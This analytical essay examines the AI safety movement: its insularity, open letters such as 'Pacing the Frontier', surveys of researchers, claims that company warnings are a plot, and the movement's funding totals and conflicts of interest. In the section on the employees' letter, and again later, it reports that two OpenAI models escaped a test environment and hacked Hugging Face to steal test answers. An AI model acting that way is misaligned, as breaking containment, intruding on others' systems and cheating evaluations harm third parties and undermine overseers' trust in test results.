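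This explains why the community became insular, but it is a weaker reason to stay insular, since the neglect has largely ended. Ahmed asks what the community will do now that it has money and influence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a technical community warned about AI before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's anxiety into political action. Insularity also means outsiders should give less weight to agreement within the field, because researchers who took the same course, read the same forum and rely on the same donors are not independent sources, even if they are all sincere.

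The community's distance from AI ethics is the best-studied part of its isolation. Timnit Gebru has complained that talk of extinction "hijacked" the conversation and drew it away from harms such as racist mortgage algorithms. Levine replied that such harms deserve a robust response and have the same root as extinction risk, AI systems that don't behave as their makers intended. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, go further and count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, which would include work on bias and privacy. They concede that people in the field don't usually use the term this way.

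Two studies have tried to measure the split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. *Mind the Gap!* draws on a network of more than 6,000 papers and finds that researchers mostly work with others on their own side, with only fragile links between the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that have already happened, and the safety papers with risks from capabilities AI may develop. Both sets raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But the ethics papers all came from two conferences and most of the safety papers from a list of safety organisations and researchers, so a paper on transparency could be counted as either depending on where it appeared.

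## How scientists, company leaders and open letters carried the warning

People are much more likely to hear about catastrophic AI risk from someone they have reason to respect than from a course in AI safety. When Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and warned about where the technology was heading, newspapers around the world reported it. Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments for two decades to a far smaller audience.

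It's fairly reasonable to give an eminent scientist's warning more weight than a stranger's, because the scientist probably knows more and has a reputation to lose. Someone new to the subject can't check the argument in an evening, so they look at who is making it to decide whether it's worth checking. Signals from prominent people that the public uses to form opinions are known as elite cues. They also make it safer for others to speak or act. One reader who sometimes talks to policymakers commented under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) that officials "know that they don't know what's important", so credible public signals give them cover.

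*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applies earlier research on when expert communities persuade governments. Experts do best when the issue is prominent but uncertain, when they can reach decision-makers early, when they have respected data, and when they are more credible and united than their opponents. Belfield thought AI experts were well placed in 2020 but expected their influence to shrink as the subject became more political. On catastrophic risk, they have always been weak on data, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count, and on unity, since LeCun publicly disagrees with Hinton and others.

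### How an open letter works

An open letter lets many experts give the same warning at once. The organisers write a short text, show it privately to people whose names will attract others, and publish it once enough of them have signed. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry before publishing its March 2023 letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. He signed anyway, partly because he knew that "given the main signatories" it could have a public impact.

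An open letter's wording limits how many people will sign it. Suppose 90 out of 100 experts think advanced AI could do serious harm, 50 of those 90 think it could cause extinction, and 20 of those 50 want to stop building it. A letter that includes all three claims gets at most 20 signatures, while a letter that mentions only serious harm could get 90. If a newspaper then reports that 90 experts fear extinction, it overstates the number by 40.

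The main letters since 2015 made very different requests. Their signature counts come from different dates, and some letters accepted anyone's signature, so the counts don't measure growth in support.

| Letter | Organiser | Signers | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Over 8,000 | Research to make AI safe and beneficial |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Over 50,000 in under two months | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
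| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Hundreds of scientists, executives and politicians | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 134,015 | A ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |
| July 2026 | Not named in the statement | 1,134 company employees at launch, 1,224 a day later | American support for tools that could slow AI development |

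The 2015 letter followed a conference in Puerto Rico. It called for safe and beneficial AI, which hardly anyone in the field could object to, so the signatures are almost no help in working out who feared extinction at the time. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, all signed. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, thinks activism in 2015 helped set the terms in which governments later wrote their AI principles, and that's plausible.

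By 2023 the institute had far more money, including a gift of cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and its request was far more demanding. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signers to find out why they had signed. They heard back from 37 and spoke to 21. Hardly any had signed because they expected a pause, and a large majority didn't share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line", and one signer hadn't read the whole letter.

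The signers agreed that companies were moving too fast. They wanted to alert regulators and the public, or to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Many worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and careless engineering than about extinction. James Koppel, who did research on programming tools at MIT, was an exception, arguing that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

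The sample is small and includes too many people from MIT, and signers with mixed feelings may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Even so, the 50,000 signatures clearly did not all come from people who feared extinction. The interviews are also evidence against the idea that signers were repeating a donor's message, because many disagreed with that message and used the letter for their own purposes.

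Two months later the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, published a 22-word statement that named the danger outright and proposed no policy. Hendrycks, the center's director, told Heaven in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* that the phrase "existential risk" would have worked like a Rorschach test, because people take it to mean different things. The drafters wrote "risk of extinction" so that nobody would think they meant economic trouble. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Altman and Google DeepMind's Hassabis. A signature on this statement is better evidence of belief in the danger than one on the pause letter, but it was also easy for a chief executive to give, because the statement didn't require anyone to do anything.

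The October 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute itself dates to September, again included a demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and strong public support. Signers included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. These names are good evidence that concern had spread across political lines, but most of the 134,015 signers have no special knowledge of AI.

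### The letter from inside the companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Soon afterwards employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that process. The signatories were not yet asking for a slowdown, as Stan explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

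Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks its drafters attracted so many signers by asking only for preparation, by writing "pace" instead of "pause", and by not spelling out the threat to human survival. Nate Soares complained about that last choice, because he thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI models that hack other companies, while some signers meant machines that wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose and defended it as a concession needed to get the signatures. Unlike with the pause letter, some signers of this one probably feared more than its wording conveyed.

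The signers' own comments varied a lot. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down the race if they are to survive. A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed but was "not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

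On the evening of the launch, someone compared the list with the number of staff on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the count, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% altogether. The other 96% weren't necessarily against the letter, since they include salespeople, lawyers and people who hadn't heard about it. Anthropic's rate was about five times Google DeepMind's, probably because Anthropic attracts people who were already worried and its chief executive's signature made it safe for them to say so, rather than because its staff know that much more about the danger.

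### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio are good test cases because campaigners cite them often and both were famous long before the AI safety movement had much money. If donors or friends in the movement created their concern, their ties to those people should predate their change of mind and help explain its timing.

Hinton had worked part-time at Google for ten years. In interviews after he left, he said he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Because of recent language models, he had come to think that digital systems might be better at learning than brains. Thousands of copies of a digital system can each learn something different and immediately share it with the others, which people can't do. Alexander quotes him as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 50%.

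Bengio, who led an AI institute in Montreal, gave a similar account. After trying ChatGPT, he concluded that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and testified to the US Senate that July. He has said he knew about the arguments years earlier but ignored them, because researchers want to feel good about their work.

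Both men had already signed the 2015 letter, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $2.4 million to Bengio's institute for research on AI safety, two-thirds of it for Bengio and his co-investigators. Bengio voiced his alarm more than five years after the grant but within months of ChatGPT's release, so the technology explains the timing much better than the grant does. The dates don't rule out a subtler effect of the money, such as surrounding him with students who took the arguments seriously.

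Alexander writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, but this was true of Hinton only after he left Google, his main financial tie. The error doesn't weaken Alexander's argument much, since it's hard to see how Google gained when its best-known scientist resigned and said its technology might kill people.

Once the technology made it look urgent, both men seem to have drawn on an argument the movement had kept making for years. But they are only two people, and campaigners talk about them because they changed their minds. LeCun won the same prize and saw the same systems, but wasn't persuaded.

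### What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys are a better guide to the whole field because the surveyors choose whom to ask before they know the answers. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which invites people who have published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts belongs to the AI safety movement, but most of its respondents don't. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used questions nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022 and received answers from 2,778 researchers, a response rate of about 15%.

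In all three surveys, the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI turns out "extremely bad", for example by causing human extinction, at 5%. The 2016 survey took place before the movement received most of its money, and the 2022 survey closed in August, before ChatGPT and the two letters of 2023. Campaigns after 2016 can't have created that level of concern, because it already existed. They don't seem to have raised the median by 2023 either, although the later surveys covered more conferences, so the samples aren't strictly comparable.

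A 15% response rate is a weakness if worried people are more likely to reply. Suppose a survey goes to 100 worried researchers and 200 others, and 20% of the worried ones answer but only 10% of the rest. Each group then returns 20 answers, so half of the respondents are worried, compared with a third of the people invited. The same correction to the 2024 survey that Alexander cites would lower the share who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad from over half to roughly a third. A third would still be a large share for a fringe belief. In the same survey, 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

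Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this is to happen because people can't control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than the disaster itself. The difference may be partly noise, since different people answered each version, but people also tend to think an outcome is more likely when they're given a vivid account of how it could happen. Most researchers probably don't have a settled estimate before they're asked.

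A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" The team concludes in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk isn't the main worry. This is consistent with the other surveys, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But it suggests that direct questions about extinction make it look more prominent in researchers' minds than it is.

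More recent studies have focused on AI that speeds up AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom ranked such AI among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewers chose people who worked at leading companies or had published on self-improvement, so the group probably took the idea more seriously than the field as a whole. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. By then, the respondents had all seen months of headlines about the subject, so this survey is much weaker evidence of independent judgement than the one from 2016.

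### Are the companies' warnings a plot?

Alexander's October 2026 essay answers people who think AI companies warn about extinction for profit. Some say the warnings are hype, because a product that could kill everyone sounds capable enough to run an office. Others say the warnings distract from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version of the argument is that the companies want regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. If AI is considered too dangerous for most people to build, the government may let a few big companies build it and ban everyone else from doing so.

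Critics voiced these suspicions before the essay appeared. When the extinction statement came out in 2023, Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society called such talk "a way to skim over everything that's happening in the present day". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Heaven that "ghost stories are contagious". Some people who dismissed the danger had commercial interests too. LeCun, who called the fears "preposterously ridiculous", was Meta's chief scientist at the time, and Aidan Gomez, who considered the debate an absurd use of time, ran the AI company Cohere.

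Critics can distrust the remedies that company leaders propose while accepting that their fear may be sincere. Leaders can believe everything they say and still choose when to say it, how loudly, and which remedy to recommend. Suppose a safety rule costs $20 million a year to follow. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the rule, while a rival with revenue of $10 million would have to close. A limit on the speed of AI development could also help the leading company stay ahead.

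Alexander calls all of the stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot like this would be "incredibly dumb".

The surveys support his claim about outside experts. In 2016, researchers were already giving a 5% chance of disaster, so company marketing in the 2020s can't be the main reason they take the risk seriously. But companies may give the same warning for different reasons. If a doctor with no financial interest agrees with a drug company that a disease is dangerous, that is good evidence about the disease but not about why the company advertises.

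Alexander's history of company leaders is mostly about Amodei, who was debating AI safety in 2013. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI labs to work with an international body. Hedley's proposal closely resembles the letter Amodei signed nine years later. In Hedley's account, which Alexander takes from The New Yorker, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" The episode is decent evidence that Amodei is sincere, but it also suggests that a sincere warning can come from a company whose other leaders have different priorities.

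The early date of a warning also doesn't show whether it came from sincere belief or business interest. OpenAI's staff could have sincerely feared superintelligence in 2017 while that fear helped OpenAI win its grant from Open Philanthropy. Similarly, people who run suicide hotlines, an example from Kuran and Sunstein, can believe in their cause and also benefit from concern about it.

The events of 2026 fit rather poorly with the theory of regulatory capture. As the government grew more worried about powerful AI, it first targeted the market leaders. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

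Companies also passed up a chance to block competitors. In July 2026 the American government was considering a ban on Chinese AI models, many of which are free to download. Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI later signed a letter defending freely available models, led by Microsoft and signed by 235 companies. A company that wanted to use safety fears to keep out rivals should have supported the ban. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, although Brockman did not oppose the ban outright, and OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as staying on good terms with Microsoft.

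The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also weaken the theory. If a slowdown mostly protects the leaders, staff at companies that are behind should oppose it, but the chief scientists of Meta and of Thinking Machines, a much smaller company, both signed. The theory may apply better to countries than to companies. In TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), experts discuss why China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". A global limit that took effect while American companies were ahead could keep them ahead, whether or not that was the intent.

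Calling such a strategy foolish isn't a very strong defence, because companies sometimes try foolish things. By September 2026, when OpenAI's Dean Ball wrote that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible", the Trump administration was still resisting a slowdown on the grounds that China wouldn't pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). So the warnings hadn't produced the rules the companies were supposedly after, but they could still have been part of a lobbying campaign that failed.

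The companies' record better fits a less dramatic explanation. They have supported general warnings while resisting particular burdens, such as the liability rules in California's SB 1047. Brockman also gave $26 million in January 2026 to a political fund that supports Trump, whose administration has mostly opposed binding rules on AI. That donation would be odd for someone who wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors, or for someone desperate for restraint.

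Sincerity is easier to judge in employees than in companies. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, says he signed the statement because he agrees with it, and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signers meant it. He may be right, but people usually vouch for their friends, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic risked little by signing because their companies had endorsed the statement. By contrast, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 opposing their own company's work on a military project. Belfield notes that Google announced in June that it wouldn't renew the contract. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is stronger evidence of belief than a signature, since Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by leaving.

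The warnings could still benefit AI companies commercially. An investor who hears that AI may soon escape human control could reasonably conclude that it will also be very good at ordinary work, and may buy shares whether or not the speaker wanted that. The same warning could also scare away customers or lead to restrictions like those Anthropic and OpenAI faced in 2026. Researchers would have to measure how sales, investment and regulation respond to the warnings to find out which effect is larger, because the speakers' sincerity doesn't settle that question.

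## Who paid for the field, and how the totals are counted

David Sacks mainly accuses charitable donors, not the AI companies, of manufacturing the concern. Roytburg reports that Sacks blames a $1 billion plot on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, with backers such as Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Sacks claims that Open Philanthropy's grants paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, and that this propaganda turned Americans against the technology.

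An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that technology has greatly improved people's lives and that AI has enormous potential but also poses "unprecedented risks". The spokesperson said that leaders across the political spectrum also see these risks, and that the foundation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. The spokesperson addressed an accusation about motives but did not say how much of the money paid for publicity, which is the part of the charge that outsiders can most easily check.

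Adelstein, the student who defended effective altruism to Roytburg, called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks's picture. Weiss-Blatt's map of the field shows hundreds of separate groups that use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. Some of them want to halt advanced AI, while Open Philanthropy has funded technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies a halt would stop. This is evidence against a single coordinated campaign, though a donor can still influence the groups it funds when they don't share a plan.

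### The main donors

Most of the money comes from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, started in 2011 and had given away about $7 billion by September 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). For most of that time, AI was a fairly small part of its work. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

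It gives two reasons for the increase. Its staff think that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, and they want charities to be ready for many new donors. They have also sped up their decisions. One $10 million grant, for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, took 12 days from the first conversation to approval.

Jaan Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel recommends grants. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts that year's round at $34.92 million, and the fund expects to distribute $63.64 million from its main round in 2026. Tallinn favours restricting AI more openly than Coefficient Giving does. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities.

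Two other large sources of money were cryptocurrency fortunes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, transformed the Future of Life Institute's finances with a gift that Weiss-Blatt values at $665 million. Bankman-Fried gave through the FTX Future Fund. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter post critical of the field's finances, estimates that the fund's collapse in November 2022 removed about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of seven fraud charges, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, as Weiss-Blatt recounts in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. Sacks named him as a backer in November 2025, three years after his funding had ended.

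The newest donors work at AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that this fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving, and that Anthropic matched some early employees' donations three to one. OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and, according to the bulletin's forecast, will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025.

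Hardly any of this new fortune can have paid for the earlier spread of concern. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, because charities for global health and animal welfare are also seeking donations from these employees.

### Why the published totals differ

Weiss-Blatt has published several totals since 2023, and the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a larger one in the spring of 2026.

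| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| About $500 million | Weiss-Blatt, 2023 | Effective altruist funding for work on AI risk since 2014 |
| Over $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt, by 2025 | The earlier count plus the Future of Life Institute's $665 million |
| $2.879 billion | Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | Past grants, transfers and commitments projected for 2026, with about 71% from Coefficient Giving |
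| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project, spring 2026 | Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes, political donations and other giving |

Weiss-Blatt compiled the first total from effective altruist organisations' websites and public donation databases, as she explains in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's "AI panic". The jump to over $1 billion came from counting the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, not from a sudden rise in grants. In a post on X preserved in *Test Information Space*, she pointed out that her $500 million total and another count of $883 million had both left it out. Adding it brought them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

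Including such a large gift was reasonable, but the sum mixes money donors spent with money one organisation received. The institute could take many years to spend its gift, and cryptocurrency can lose value before its owner sells it.

Transfers between organisations cause a different problem, because the same money can be counted more than once. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a fund, which passes $4 million to a training organisation, which hands out $1 million in small grants. Adding up what everybody received gives $15 million, although the donor gave only $10 million. The bulletin includes a caution about this because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which has begun making its own grants.

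The October 2026 total also includes money that donors had only planned to give. Coefficient Giving's 71% is about $2.04 billion. Its own figures for 2024 and 2025 total $519 million, and it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, so about half of its share may be money for 2026. Much of that will pay for later work, which can't have added to concern about AI in 2025. Its latest grant to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that resist it, covers two years, and a grant to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, covers three.

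Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* uses a much broader definition. Its $5.9 billion total includes $3.9 billion in Coefficient Giving grants for all purposes. The foundation has funded global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research as well as AI safety. Pollard reports that in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply, to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* credits its health grants with saving over 100,000 lives. Yet a Bull Moose Project press release describes the whole sum as money spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes".

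Only about a fifth of that $3.9 billion seems to have gone to AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the foundation's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million. That can't include everything from 2024 and 2025, when the foundation committed $519 million, but even if the two figures don't overlap, they add up to only $855 million, or 22% of the $3.9 billion. Bull Moose also seems to have missed some grants. The foundation had given about $7 billion by September 2026 and was on track to give $2 billion that year, so it must have given around $5 billion before 2026.

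Another $611 million is political giving, 99.8% of it to Democrats. Moskovitz gave $135 million of this, and the other donors include LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. These donations bring influence, and it's fair to ask what Moskovitz wants from politicians, but a donation to a Democratic candidate supports that candidate's positions on abortion and taxes as much as any position on AI.

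The $37.8 billion that Bull Moose says is still to come depends on Anthropic's share price. It matches an estimate of what the co-founders' 80% pledge was worth at an earlier valuation. By November the same pledge was worth $112 billion, though no one had pledged more shares. The pledge also doesn't specify who will receive the money.

Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticises the New York Post's reporting of these numbers. The Post presented the $5.9 billion as evidence of what "doomers" were spending, and quoted the head of Build American AI without mentioning that a political fund backed by AI investors runs the group. Pixel Envy adds that Bull Moose shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. These ties are a reason to check the arithmetic, but they don't make it wrong. The better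 objection is that most of the $5.9 billion had nothing to do with AI.

### How much of the money paid for persuasion?

Spending in 2025 is the easiest to break down, because the money had already gone out and the bulletin lists it by donor. The five largest donors gave about $535 million that year. Several smaller funds gave perhaps another $20 million, but some of that was other donors' money, so the table below leaves these funds out to avoid counting it twice.

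| Donor and purpose, 2025 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: technical research, security and field-building | 351 |
| Coefficient Giving: policy work and everything else | about 49 |
| Longview Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Schmidt Sciences: mixed purposes | 135 |
| Total | 535 |

The $49 million is the gap between the bulletin's $400 million estimate for Coefficient Giving and the foundation's own figure of $351 million. It's only a rough guide to policy spending. The bulletin's estimate is the sum of public grants from two of the foundation's funds, which may include work on other global risks, while the foundation's figure may include private grants that are missing from the bulletin's estimate.

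Research and field-building are hard to separate within the $351 million, but individual grants suggest that research takes a large share. Redwood received $36 million in November 2025. The next year Coefficient Giving approved more than $70 million for Redwood, $68 million for Epoch and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Training reaches more people for less money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that BlueDot's courses had trained over 4,500 people. It also lists policy grants to think tanks such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security, which studied ways to build controls into AI chips.

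The only estimate so far of spending on persuasion comes from former staff of the Center for AI Policy, who thought that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. At that rate, advocacy received less than $16 million of the $535 million for 2025. It would make up less than $30 million of the $1 billion in Sacks's charge, and Bull Moose's headline figure would be about 200 times too large as a measure of persuasion. The center's staff had a reason to make advocacy look neglected, since they had just run out of money for it. But even if the true share were five times as high, 85% of Sacks's $1 billion would have gone to things other than advocacy.

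These figures cover only advocacy in a narrow sense. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that for a decade wealthy donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into efforts to convince leading institutions that the danger was real. Much of that money is recorded as research or training. But a RAND analyst who convinces an official about chip controls is also, in a sense, doing advocacy, and so perhaps is a Tarbell fellow who writes about AI risk for a newspaper. Sacks's charge is better supported if it is that donors paid to influence experts and officials. But he described a publicity campaign that changed the minds of ordinary Americans, and until 2026 that kind of work received a small part of the money.

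Advocacy funding then grew quickly. Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation, had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That is at least five times the estimate for all advocacy in 2025. The group doesn't have to name its donors, so a count based on foundations' grant lists would probably miss most of the money. The group's only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Still, $80 million is less than 5% of the roughly $1.8 billion that the bulletin's funders expected to give in 2026.

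### Comparison with industry and climate philanthropy

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $376.1 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*. The 2025 figure is about 700 times what the five main donors gave to AI safety, although the companies' filings don't separate AI from their other data centres. This comparison helps in judging whether safety research can keep up with the technology, but much less in judging who influences the public, because companies build data centres to sell computing.

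Political money is a fairer comparison. Leading the Future, the industry-backed fund that runs Build American AI, raised $125 million in 2025, about eight times the estimate for all AI safety advocacy that year. Its contributors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic backs a political group on the other side, so money from AI companies and their leaders now supports both. Sacks's description of a rich network that buys influence over AI policy fits Leading the Future at least as well as it fits the donors he accused.

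Philanthropists also give far more to climate change than to AI safety. Coefficient Giving cites an estimate of $9 billion to $15 billion for climate change in 2023, and calculates that this was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. The foundation was appealing for more donors, so it had a reason to stress the gap. The gap has since narrowed. If climate giving stayed the same and AI safety received $1.8 billion in 2026, climate change would receive five to eight times as much.

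### Watchdogs that share donors with the companies they judge

Some donors have a financial interest in the companies their grantees examine. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and is an observer on its board. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates twelve AI companies on 65 criteria and consistently ranks Anthropic first. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and advises on how to calculate the ratings. SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

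Moskovitz and Tuna also invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't personally profit from it. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that gave about $30 million in 2025, invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's staff in January 2025. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

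There is little evidence that these ties have biased anyone's judgement. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no sign that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. But the downgrades don't show what a rater with other donors would have concluded. If an early investor in a drug company paid for the institute that tests its drugs, patients would expect to be told about the investment whatever the tests found. AI safety organisations could likewise disclose such ties without waiting for proof of bias.

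Depending on a single donor is a problem even without a conflict of interest. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. This may only reflect the timing of grants, but an organisation whose income can fall that far has good reason to keep its largest donor happy. Coefficient Giving declined a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, whose founder described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Rejected applicants often feel that way, but the foundation itself acknowledges that it supplies a concentrated share of the money and that other donors could correct its blind spots. It says many of its top grantees want no single donor to provide more than half of their funding.

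Donations from AI company staff could reduce this dependence but worsen the conflict of interest. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. If donors planned to give watchdogs $10 billion in an AI company's shares, a damning investigation that lowered the share price by 10% would cut the watchdogs' future income by $1 billion.

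METR, which tests new models before their release, found donors outside the usual network. It still depends on AI companies to give it access to the models, and no law requires them to do so.

None of this supports Sacks's charge very well. A donor with shares in Anthropic has a financial reason to want the company to look safe, or to want rules that hurt its rivals more than they hurt Anthropic. It's harder to see how that donor would profit from public distrust of AI in general.

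### Money spent and minds changed

Even an accurate total can mislead readers about how many people the money persuaded. The biggest increases in giving came in 2025 and 2026, well after Hinton and Bengio had warned publicly about the risk. Coefficient Giving attributes its increase largely to rapid progress in AI, which the public could also see. If that progress both worries the public and prompts donors to give more, funding and concern will rise together even if the grants persuade nobody.

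Money can buy attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. View counts don't measure persuasion, since viewers may have come away unconvinced or already have agreed.

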